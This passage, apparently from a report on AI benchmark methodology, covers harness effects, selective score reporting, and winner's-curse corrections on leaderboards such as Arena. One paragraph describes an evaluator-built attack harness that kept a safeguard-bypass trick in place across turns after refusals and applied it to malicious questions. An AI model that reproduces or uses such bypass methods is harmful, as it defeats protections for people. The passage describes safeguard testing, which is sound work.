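Both patterns appear in Shi and colleagues' results on Harbor-Index, their selection of 82 difficult tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 28.0% with its developer's scaffold and 19.5% with Terminus-2, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed 20.7% and 15.9%. For these two models, the average difference between scaffolds (6.7 points) is slightly larger than the average difference between models (5.5 points). If we replace Claude Opus 4.8 with MiMo V2.5 Pro, which passed 2.4% with either scaffold, the average difference between models is five times as large as the average difference between scaffolds.

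The choice of scaffolds matters just as much. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for every pairing of ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 office, software and other work tasks, with partial credit for incomplete work. The formula above gives very different answers depending on which of these pairings are included.

| Scores included | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and random error |
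|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 models, all 7 scaffolds | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without the two weakest models | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Also without the scaffold Nanobot | 44% | 5% | 51% |

Dropping Gemma and Qwen, the two weakest models, makes models and scaffolds look about equally important. Also dropping Nanobot, the worst scaffold for five of the remaining eight models, makes the model's share about ten times the scaffold's. A grid that includes a poor scaffold will show a large harness effect. In the SWE-bench experiment, leaving out the most minimal scaffold cuts the ratio from 7.8 to 3.3.

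The last column contains a lot of noise because Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once. If repeated runs of a task had a standard deviation of 25 points, noise alone would account for about two-thirds of the bottom row's value in that column.

*MedicalHarness* did repeat its runs, testing five open-weight models with five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and repeated runs for 18%. Model variance exceeded harness variance for every kind of task. On questions about long patient histories, for example, harness variance was 0.64 times model variance, but that ratio rises to 1.45 with only the three models in the paper's main results.

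*MedicalHarness* also proves that the interaction adds the same amount to harness variance and to model variance. Comparing the two variances therefore shows only which main effect is larger. A ratio near 1 could mean that models and harnesses matter equally and independently, or that results depend almost entirely on which model is paired with which harness.

*DeltaScience* (2026) supports the view that the harness can affect scores more than the model does, but it makes few comparisons. On its 65 research tasks, the model HY4 scored 38.3 with one scaffold and 27.3 with another, while changing the model within a scaffold changed the score by only 5 to 6 points. HY4 was the only model run with two scaffolds, and most of the model changes were between close relatives, such as HY4 and its smaller Flash version. Scores across all eleven systems ranged from 19.8 to 61.3. The weaker scaffold also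 scored zero on all 11 tasks that required specialised chemistry tools, which accounts for about 2 points of the 11-point gap between HY4's scores.

Other results fit the same explanation. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares public scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. With the Terminus-2 scaffold, OpenAI models' scores rose from 35.2% for GPT-5 to 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Changing the scaffold raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score to as much as 78.4%. The two model updates added about twice as many points as the best scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that on Agents' Last Exam, the scores of twelve models using the same scaffold differed by up to 16.8 points, while one model's scores with five scaffolds differed by up to 4.9 points.

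The claim is much easier to satisfy when it covers only models of similar ability, since these differ little by definition. It is still useful, because the top few models on a leaderboard are usually similar in ability, and readers comparing them should assume that a different scaffold could change their order. This is much less of a concern when comparing this year's best model with one from two years ago.

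### Good matches and lucky matches

Yao and colleagues, *MedicalHarness* and *When Agents Fail* (2026) all report that no scaffold was best for every model. Some mismatches between model and scaffold are too large to be noise. In Yao and colleagues' grid, Qwen scored 25.9 with the Goose scaffold, about 24 points less than predicted from the model and scaffold effects alone. In *When Agents Fail*, MiniMax scored 18 points higher with OpenCode than with DeepAgents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, averaged over four attempts.

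Small differences between good scaffolds are less convincing. *MedicalHarness* compared the best and second-best scaffold for each of 20 combinations of model and task type, and the best scaffold's lead was statistically significant in only two. In the experiment on SWE-bench Verified, two models swapped places in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds, which mostly confirms that the models were close. Six is the most swaps possible with three models and three scaffolds, and three equally good models would produce 4.5 on average by chance.

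In a better test, Yao and colleagues chose the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks, then checked the choice on other tasks. Compared with using one scaffold for all the models, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. Matching scaffolds to models seems to help agents finish the last part of a task more than it helps their average score.

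A developer's own scaffold doesn't reliably give its model an advantage either. In Shi and colleagues' results on the 82 tasks, developers' own scaffolds helped all three leading models, by 2.4 to 8.5 points. But *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared developers' scaffolds with a neutral one on 80 private coding tasks and found no clear average advantage for either. It estimated differences of −2.9 and +1.9 points for the two models, with a plausible range of −11.7 to +5.9 for the first. For Claude Opus 4.8, the better scaffold depended on the kind of work. *SciWorkBench* (2026) likewise found that the effect of switching between Claude Code and Codex varied with the model and the scientific field.

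*MedicalHarness* also found that, on two of its four kinds of task, scores differed between scaffolds mainly because the agent answered more often with some than with others. The share of runs that ended with an answer varied by as much as 54 points between scaffolds. On questions that the model answered with every scaffold, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Reporting the answer rate next to the score would show whether a weak result comes from wrong answers or missing ones.

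### Launch tables with borrowed scores

In one week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models with tables of benchmark scores. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) traced where the scores came from. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Meta announced 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, OpenAI 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, Google 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. These scores came from more than one experiment, so they are not a true ranking.

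Google and Meta say in their notes on methods that they took competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard. Google also says it copied one model's score on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, from Anthropic's announcement. Four consecutive competitor scores in OpenAI's table exactly match those in Anthropic's, which Marie considers strong evidence of copying.

Two models appear in both Anthropic's and Meta's tables for AutomationBench, and their scores show how badly such mixing can go wrong.

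| AutomationBench score | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| In Anthropic's table | 26.9% | 19.6% |
| In Meta's table | 50.3% | 46.7% |

Claude Opus 5 leads in both rows. But a table that combined Anthropic's score for Claude Opus 5 with Meta's score for GPT-5.6 Sol would show Opus 5 almost 20 points behind. Marie suspects that the benchmark version, harness, tools, budgets or scoring differed, but there isn't enough published information to tell which.

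A company's new model gets the latest harness, the highest reasoning setting and a search for good settings, while its competitors may get an older score from a setup that nobody tuned for them. The resulting bias nearly always favours the company that makes the table. Marie objects to this unequal treatment, but not to quoting published scores, which can be fairer than running a competitor's model with an unfamiliar setup.

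### What benchmark papers disclose

Readers could allow for some of these differences if publications described the harness. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) opens with two reports whose scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell which to cite. The reports had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed in the meantime without a clear record of its versions.

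They then checked eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older question-and-answer or coding benchmarks. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for its description of the benchmark version, harness, model settings, cost and types of failure, and averaged the marks. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66.

None of the eight agent papers fully described its harness. Seven got half marks, typically because they described the scaffold and tools but did not identify the exact image of the test machine. Many images are identified only by a name, such as "latest", which the maintainers can later assign to different contents. A digest, a fingerprint calculated from the image's contents that changes whenever they do, would let anyone confirm that two evaluations used the same image. None of the eight papers reported what it cost to run the models, so a reader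 cannot tell whether a result came from a single attempt or was the best of a thousand.

This was a small audit by one person, and some marks were borderline. SWE-bench got 0 for its harness because the original paper tested models without a scaffold, but another auditor might have called that question inapplicable. The audit covered only papers that introduce benchmarks, so it doesn't measure how well companies describe their harnesses when they launch models. The finding about digests is the most reliable, because whether a paper gives a digest is a yes-or-no question.

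Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest having the harness write these details to a file after every run, which would take almost no work once someone had set it up. The file should include the date, because companies sometimes switch an existing model name to a newer model.

### Which comparison supports which claim

Disclosure lets readers see that two scores are not comparable, but evaluators still have to produce scores that are. The simplest way is to run every model on one locked harness, which takes ten benchmark runs for ten models. This gives a clear ranking, but only for that harness. In the example, A ranks first on the old harness and B ranks first on the new one.

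A full grid runs every model on every harness and shows whether one model's lead over another depends on the harness, but it is expensive. Ten models and seven harnesses need 70 runs of the benchmark, before any repeats. Shi and colleagues spent over $300,000 on 16 combinations of model and scaffold.

The interaction is also harder to measure than a lead on one harness. Suppose each of the four scores in the example comes from one run of 500 items, with a standard deviation of 28 points between runs of an item. Each score then has a standard error of 1.25 points for those items, and B's lead on one harness has a standard error of 1.8. The change in B's lead between harnesses depends on all four scores, so its standard error is 2.5. The change of 6 points would be just large enough to distinguish from noise, but a change of 3 wouldn't.

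An evaluator can also give each model the best harness available for it. This suits a claim about how well each complete system can perform, but the result depends on how hard the evaluator searched for a harness. If a company tries 50 setups for its own model and one for its rival's, the difference in scores partly reflects the difference in effort. Choosing a harness by its score on the test itself also inflates that score.

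In its playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI recommends choosing the test setup to fit the claim. For a claim that a system can do something, it recommends the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably be expected to use. For a claim that one system outperforms another under shared conditions, it recommends fixing the tasks, scoring and budget, and using either one harness or a small set chosen in advance. If each system gets its own optimised setup, the report should call the result a comparison between systems.

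Testing safeguards requires another kind of harness, one that a determined attacker might build. The UK AI Security Institute used Codex to write one for GPT-5.5. The harness inserted a reusable trick for bypassing the model's safeguards, kept it in place across turns even after the model blocked a request, and applied it to each malicious question. A standard harness would have tested only the model's resistance to simpler attacks.

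The recommended small set of harnesses seems the best compromise for comparing models. Running every model with, for example, a neutral scaffold and two developers' scaffolds costs three times as much as using a single locked harness, but it shows whether the ranking changes with the harness. Evaluators should report each score separately, because an average would depend on the arbitrary choice of harnesses as much as the variance shares do.

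As with prompts, a claim that a model is *not* dangerous should be based on its score with the best harness, not its average across harnesses. If extra safeguards were required above 72% in the opening example, B would need them because of its score on the new harness, even though its mean is 66%.

### Re-baselining: METR's Time Horizon 1.1

Benchmark owners who change a harness have to decide which older models to run again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) documents one such change in unusual detail. In January 2026, METR expanded the task set behind its time-horizon estimates from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a task was easy to exploit, or the scorer had errors. The number of tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. At the same time, METR replaced Vivaria, its own software for running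 evaluations, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the first version. It left out some because they were no longer publicly available and others because they had never been close to the best of their time. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the scaffold just to use its tools.

The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, but they did not all move in the same direction.

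| Model | First version (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times GPT-4's in the first version and 59 times in the second. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things. Rerunning the old models makes their results comparable with those of new models, but it can't show which growth rate is more accurate.

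The table also shows why an evaluator can't convert old scores by adding a fixed amount or percentage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an estimate of 122 minutes in the first version and none in the new one. It looks slightly weaker than GPT-5 if compared with GPT-5's old estimate of 138 minutes, but far behind if compared with the new estimate of 214. Applying Claude Opus 4.5's percentage rise to Sonnet 4.5's old score would give 135 minutes, while applying GPT-5's would give 189.

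METR changed the tasks and the software at the same time, so it ran extra tests to separate their effects. For o3, these tests cover every combination of task set and software.

| Time horizon of o3 (minutes) | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 94 | 78 |
| Revised tasks | 116 | 119 |

On average, the revised tasks raised the estimate by 37% and the new software lowered it by 8%. These figures have wide margins of error, but they support METR's view that the tasks caused most of the change. But on the original tasks, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold happened to suit those two.

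Some older models can no longer be run, so evaluators need to plan for models being retired. METR used its old software to test two models on the new tasks before their developer withdrew them, and it says so in a footnote. For its trend since 2019, it combined new estimates with old ones for the three earliest models and again got a doubling time of about 196 days. Mixing versions does little harm to this trend because it covers about twelve doublings, and a twofold error in the earliest estimates equals only one doubling. In a comparison of two current models, the same error would decide which one looked better.

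Version numbers should cover the analysis as well as the tasks and software. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in how it fitted its curves had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. The correction didn't require running any model again. Evaluators who keep the result of every run can apply a corrected analysis to all the models, including retired ones, and those who keep the full outputs can also apply a corrected scorer. Only changes to what the model sees or can do require new runs. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, and it keeps the first version of its estimates online next to the current one.

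## Testing many versions and reporting the best

A comparison between two companies' models can be unfair even when both use the same tasks, harness and budget, if one company submits a single version and the other tests 27 and publishes only the highest score. The highest of several noisy scores is usually above the model's true performance, by an amount that a short calculation can estimate.

### How much of a winning score is luck

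Suppose a developer tests *N* versions of a model that are all equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with standard error *e*. Half of such scores fall below the true score, so the chance that all of ten versions do is only 1 in 1,024. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that one score falls below *x*, the chance that the highest of *N* does is *F*(*x*)^*N*. Averaging over this distribution gives

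expected highest score = true score + *c* × *e*

where *c* depends only on *N*. It is 1.54 for ten versions and 2.00 for 27. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of ten identical versions will on average score about 15 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20.

Real versions differ in their true scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of *s* and the measurement error has a standard deviation of *e*, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *e*²). The winner leads the average version by *c* times that amount, where *c* grows with the number of versions tested. On average, a share *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²) of this lead is real and the rest is luck.

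| Versions tested | *c* | Inflation if all are identical (*e* = 10) | Winner's lead over the average if they differ (*s* = *e* = 10) | Luck in that lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 22 | 11 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 28 | 14 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 32 | 16 |

When the versions truly differ in quality, the winner's lead is larger but luck contributes less to it, because a lucky version can lose to a better one. The calculation assumes that the versions' errors are independent. Versions tested on the same items share some error, which doesn't affect which one scores highest, so *e* should include only the errors that differ between versions.

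### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a model with score *A* beats one with score *B* is

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

A lead of 50 points therefore means winning about 57% of the time. Against evenly matched opponents, a score based on *n* votes has a standard error of about 347/√*n*, which is 10 points for 1,200 votes and 6.3 points for 3,000.

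In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site using data on two million votes and 243 models from 42 providers. To find unannounced models, they also ran 5,864 comparisons of their own between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. Based on the answers, they attributed 27 models on the main leaderboard to Meta, ten to Google, seven to Amazon and none to academic labs. Meta's versions were on the site shortly before the company released Llama 4. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 versions then made one public, and it ranked second.

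The counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about its origin and 14 models gave no usable answer. They also leave out 16 more Meta models on the site's image leaderboard. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

Singh and colleagues then simulated a developer whose versions have an average score of 1200. Publishing the best of 20 raised the score by about 50 points. In an earlier version of the simulation, the gain was about 100. By the formula above, a 50-point lead with 20 versions implies that the measured scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each version had 3,000 votes, luck would account for only about 3 of the 50 points, and the rest would come from the true differences between versions that the simulation assumed.

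"The Leaderboard Illusion" also tested the effect of submitting several versions to the real Chatbot Arena. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The error ranges were about 21 points either way. If those are 95% ranges, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so some of the gap probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

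### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Private testing also gives a company data, because every comparison sends it a prompt from an Arena visitor. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%.

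Several of Arena's practices contributed to this. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Companies that served their own models saw every prompt sent to those models, but companies whose models ran on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data. Arena had also nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, including 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

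Retiring models can distort the ranking of those that remain. In a simulation with four models, the mix of prompts changed halfway through, and removing one model at that point altered the final ranking. The removed model's earlier results still counted, but they came from prompts that were no longer typical.

To estimate how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model with different shares of it. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, with another language model as judge. The win rate against Llama 3.1 8B was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% when Arena data made up 30% of the training mix, and 49.9% when it made up 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, so the training seems to have taught the model to answer Arena-style prompts rather than made it better overall. Training on one month's prompts is also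 useful for the next month's test, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* first objects that the simulation's result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions differ, which is correct. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes luck with the choice of a truly better version, which a benchmark ought to help with. The formula supports this too, since nearly all of the simulated 50 points would come from real differences between the versions. However, the chosen version is better only at winning votes on Arena, and customers benefit from the choice only if the company releases the version it tested.

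The two sides disagree less than it seems about how much luck alone inflates the best score. In Arena's simulation, the best of 50 identical versions, with 3,000 votes each, scored about 11 points too high. Singh and colleagues calculated 17.7, but they replaced *c* with √(2 ln *N*), an approximation that is accurate only for large *N*, as Hu and Tang (2026) note in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. The exact value of *c* gives 14.3. The inflation is larger when there are fewer votes. With 1,000 votes per version, the standard error is 11 points and the inflation is about 25.

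LMArena also argues that the bias quickly disappears as new votes come in, but this depends on whether the site keeps counting the old votes. The highest-scoring of 27 identical versions with 3,000 votes each starts with a score about 13 points too high. If the site adds 2,000 new votes and averages them with the old ones, the score is still nearly 8 points too high. If it uses only the new votes, the bias disappears immediately, but the score has a standard error of 8 points.

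The reply points out that the error ranges of the two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. With error ranges this wide, the higher score from two identical copies is about 6 points too high on average.

The operators deny that large companies get special treatment. They write that any provider may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. But providers that test more versions still get more inflated scores under this rule. With a standard error of 10 points, a company with 27 identical versions gains 20 points from luck on average, while a lab with one model to test gains nothing. The operators also say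 their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but in the same reply they promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier wording had not made this clear.

Two of the remaining disputes concern data, so the formula can't settle them. LMArena says that open models had 40.9% of the votes, not 8.8%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding Singh and colleagues' 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.5%, so there is little disagreement about the total. LMArena is also right that the 112% gain is not an Arena result, because ArenaHard has a fixed set of prompts and no human voters. The experiment makes it likely that Arena data helps on Arena, but it doesn't show by how many points. The operators say they show the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is a reasonable motive,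 but the practice still gives more data to the companies that are already ahead.

### Arena's current policy

The 30 April 2026 edition of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* explicitly allows every provider to test several unreleased model versions, subject to capacity. Each version gets an anonymous label and stays up until it has enough votes for a stable score (at least 1,000) or the provider withdraws it. Arena then sends the results privately to the provider and removes the version. If the provider later releases that model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

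This is stricter than the plan in the 2025 reply, which would have marked scores only when a provider had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it or withhold the score. Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing the score of every private version and limiting each provider to, for example, three at a time. A limit of three would cap the average inflation at about 8 points when scores have a standard error of 10 points. The current policy has no fixed limit, and readers still don't learn how many versions a company tested. Arena also has a commercial interest in good relations with developers. Its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

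### Runs, checkpoints and settings

The same arithmetic applies when a developer has only one model. Suppose it runs a 500-item benchmark five times and reports the best run. If an item's score has a standard deviation of 28 points between runs, as in the earlier examples, each run of the benchmark has a standard error of 1.25 points. For five runs *c* is 1.16, so luck alone makes the reported score about 1.5 points too high.

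Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training. Those from the last stage are often nearly equal, so the highest-scoring one leads mostly by luck. If 20 checkpoints have true scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the same standard error of 1.25, the highest-scoring one leads the average by about 2.5 points, of which only about 0.3 come from a higher true score.

When evaluators report the best of several prompts, how much the score is inflated depends on what it is used to predict. In the earlier example, the choice of prompt shifted scores with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of ten prompts on 500 items would then score about 6.6 points above the average prompt, and about 5.7 of those points would carry over to new items. The score would therefore be less than a point too high for a product with that prompt built in, but about 6.6 points too high for customers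 who write their own prompts.

Even a single attempt can be biased if the developer publishes it only when it looks good. Suppose a change makes an agent worse by one standard error. Luck will make the new version look better 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that in those cases the measured change is too high by an average of 1.53 standard errors.

### One success in several tries

A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent try has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five tries. Developers call these two figures pass@1 and pass@5. An average pass@1 of 30% across a benchmark doesn't guarantee a pass@5 of 83%, because the model might always solve 30% of the tasks and never solve the others, in which case pass@5 would also be 30%.

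Pass@5 is a fair measure when the user can recognise a success, can make five tries and loses little from the failures. This is true for a mathematician with an automatic proof checker, or an attacker who needs only one way into a network. It is not true for a customer using a travel agent, who would be harmed by four wrong bookings before the right one. A table that compares one model's pass@5 with another's pass@1 is misleading regardless of the use.

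When a model makes several attempts at a task, identifying a successful one can be harder than producing it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran three models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. A single attempt solved about 68% of the tasks on average. The figure rose to 72.3% when the models made five attempts and chose one themselves, and to 82.0% when the researchers used the benchmark's own tests to choose. A user without such tests would get the smaller gain, so a developer that reports 82% should say how it chose among the attempts.

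### Tuning a scaffold on the tasks that are then scored

A scaffold has many parts to adjust, and developers now use agents to adjust them. The agent reads the records of earlier runs, rewrites the prompts, tools or retry rules, tests the new scaffold and repeats the process. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this method scored the final scaffold on the same tasks that had guided the search. Those scores may therefore reflect adaptive overfitting to the tasks.

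They repeated the procedure for five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with the benchmark's tests available as feedback, and compared it with simpler ways of using the same number of attempts.

| Method | One try with the final scaffold | Any success in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 67.6% | not given |
| Automatically rewritten scaffold | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Original scaffold, five separate attempts | not applicable | 82.0% |
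| Original scaffold, each attempt building on the last | not applicable | 87.1% |

The rewritten scaffold gained 2.1 points on a single try, which could easily be noise, even though these same tasks had guided the rewriting. Most of its apparent success came from having five attempts, and the original scaffold did better when given five attempts. The rewritten scaffolds also helped little on tasks not used in the search.

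Results were better on games, where adapting the scaffold to each game raised scores by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and 11% on EdgeBench, relative to a fixed scaffold with the same budget. The adaptation is part of playing the game in these experiments, so the score is a fair measure of a system that can practise on its task. It wouldn't reliably show how well the finished scaffold does on a new game.

Tuning on very few items causes much more inflation. In Hu and Tang's experiments, small language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept the best if it beat the current one. When they tuned on the same 16 items throughout, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate items. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Some of the excess built up over many rounds of feedback, as described earlier for reused tests. GEPA, a widely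 used program for improving prompts, had the same problem. With 16 items, its scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on a question-sorting task where the real gain was 19.2, and a gain of 6.2 points on school maths where the new prompt was 0.9 points worse.

The effect is smaller when the prompts compete on a larger set of questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* reports that the best tuned prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, on average, in tests on maths and law questions. Part of that gap is a real advantage of the winning prompt, because the reference is close to a plain average over all the shortlisted prompts. It gives a prompt that scores 35% only about 5% more weight than one that scores 30%. Choosing the winner on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half lowered its score by only 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is a better estimate of how much luck had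 raised it.

### Correcting the winner's score

Choosing the version with the highest score is usually still sensible, because that version is the most likely to be the best. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a new version, and none reliably led to a better final result. But the score that the developer reports for the winner needs correcting.

The simplest correction is to test the winner again on new items and report only the new score. Rerunning it on the old items corrects for a lucky run but not for items that happen to suit it. The retest can be small. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 new items, which took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced the gain's typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Measuring gains of a few points would still take a few hundred new items.

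If there are no new items, the developer can split the existing ones, as described earlier for prompt tuning. The result of a single split depends partly on chance, so *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* averages over ten splits. Splitting leaves fewer items for choosing between versions, so the developer is slightly more likely to miss the best one.

Shrinking the score uses all the items for both purposes. The developer moves the winner's score towards the average of all the versions and keeps only the share of its lead that is likely to be real:

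corrected score = average + (*s*²/(*s*² + *e*²)) × (winner's score − average)

Suppose ten versions average 60%, their scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The variance of the scores is 9, of which 4 is error, so *s*², the variance from real differences between versions, is about 5. The correction therefore keeps 5/9 of the winner's lead over the average, which lowers a winning score of 65% to 62.8%. With only ten versions, the estimate of *s*² is rough. In one of Hu and Tang's checks with 16 items, shrinking cut the average overstatement of the winners' leads from 5.0 points to 0.6, but they found that it can't remove the inflation that builds up when a search reuses the same items.

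Leaderboard owners also need to correct the top score, because it is the highest of many even if every developer submits only once. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the inflation by drawing random sets of items from the benchmark, with repeats allowed. They rank all the entries on each set and measure how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on the full benchmark. The correction is the average excess, scaled down because the random sets are smaller. To check the method on 14 benchmarks, they ranked models on half of the items and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

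For the 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the correction lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The simple formula for 173 identical, independent entries would have lowered them by almost 5 points, but the real inflation is smaller because most entries were too weak to win by luck and all of them faced the same 500 items. Even so, the 0.9-point correction is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a test of only 50 items. It accounts only for luck in the choice of items, not for versions that a developer tested privately and never submitted.

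To estimate how much luck inflated the best score, readers need the developer to publish *N*, the number of versions, runs and settings it tried. They can then multiply *c* by the standard error to get a ceiling on the average inflation from luck. If a company reports 70% on 500 items, with a standard error of 2 points, and says it tried 20 versions, the ceiling is 3.7 points. Publishing all 20 scores is better, because readers can then estimate *s* and shrink the best score.

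## Choosing which tests to run and which to publish

If developers publish how many versions they tried, readers can adjust a benchmark score for that number. When a launch announcement leaves out a benchmark, readers have no score to adjust, and what they can infer depends on why the result is missing.

### Not run, not published or partly published

A developer may skip a benchmark because it is expensive, irrelevant or likely to produce a poor score. The developer then has no score to publish, but an outsider can run the benchmark if its items and the model are both available.

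A score may also be missing because the developer ran the benchmark and kept the result private. This is selective reporting if the score itself was the reason. Outsiders can't distinguish this case from a benchmark that nobody ran, so the meaning of a missing score depends on how the developer chooses which benchmarks to run and which scores to publish. Suppose a developer runs half of the relevant benchmarks, chosen without regard to the likely result. Its model beats the main rival on half of those, and the developer publishes every win but only one loss in five. The scores for 70% of the relevant benchmarks will then be missing, and the model would lose on about 64% of these. If the developer ran every benchmark and published scores by the same rule, all the missing scores would be losses.

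Finally, a developer may publish a score that leaves out some of the items. A reader who knows the counts can work out the range of possible full scores. In the earlier example, the model solved 340 of 477 items, so its score on all 500 would be between 68.0% and 72.6%, depending on how many of the 23 missing items it solved. Leaving items out is fair if the evaluator leaves out the same ones for every model, as Epoch AI does with the 16 SWE-bench Verified tasks it couldn't validate.

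The choice of test items affects a score much more when most of the items are left out. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The failure rate was 27.4% on randomly chosen tasks and 53.0% on tasks that a language model had judged difficult, which correspond to scores of about 73% and 47%. A developer could presumably raise its score by choosing tasks that look easy.

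### Bounds for missing results

Suppose 15 benchmarks are relevant to a claim, and a developer reports six of them with a mean score of 80%. The six scores add up to 480 points. If the model would score 0% on the other nine, its mean over all 15 is 480/15, or 32%. If it would score 100% on all nine, the mean is (480 + 900)/15, or 92%. In general, if a developer reports a share *r* of the benchmarks with a mean of *m* percent, the mean over all of them lies between

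*r* × *m* and *r* × *m* + 100 × (1 − *r*)

The gap between the bounds depends only on the share of benchmarks that are missing, so here it is 60 points no matter how high the six published scores are.

These bounds allow for any result, including a strong model scoring zero. A more realistic estimate needs an assumption about how the developer chose which scores to publish. If the 15 scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the developer publishes the six highest, the mean of those six will be about 14 points above the mean of all 15, so a published mean of 80% would imply an overall mean of about 66%.

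Developers probably care more about beating rivals than about high scores, and wins are even easier to select than high scores. If two models are equally good and each has a 50% chance of winning any one benchmark, either model has about an 85% chance of winning at least 6 of 15, which would give its developer six wins to publish. Even a model with only a 30% chance of winning each benchmark has about a 28% chance of winning at least six.

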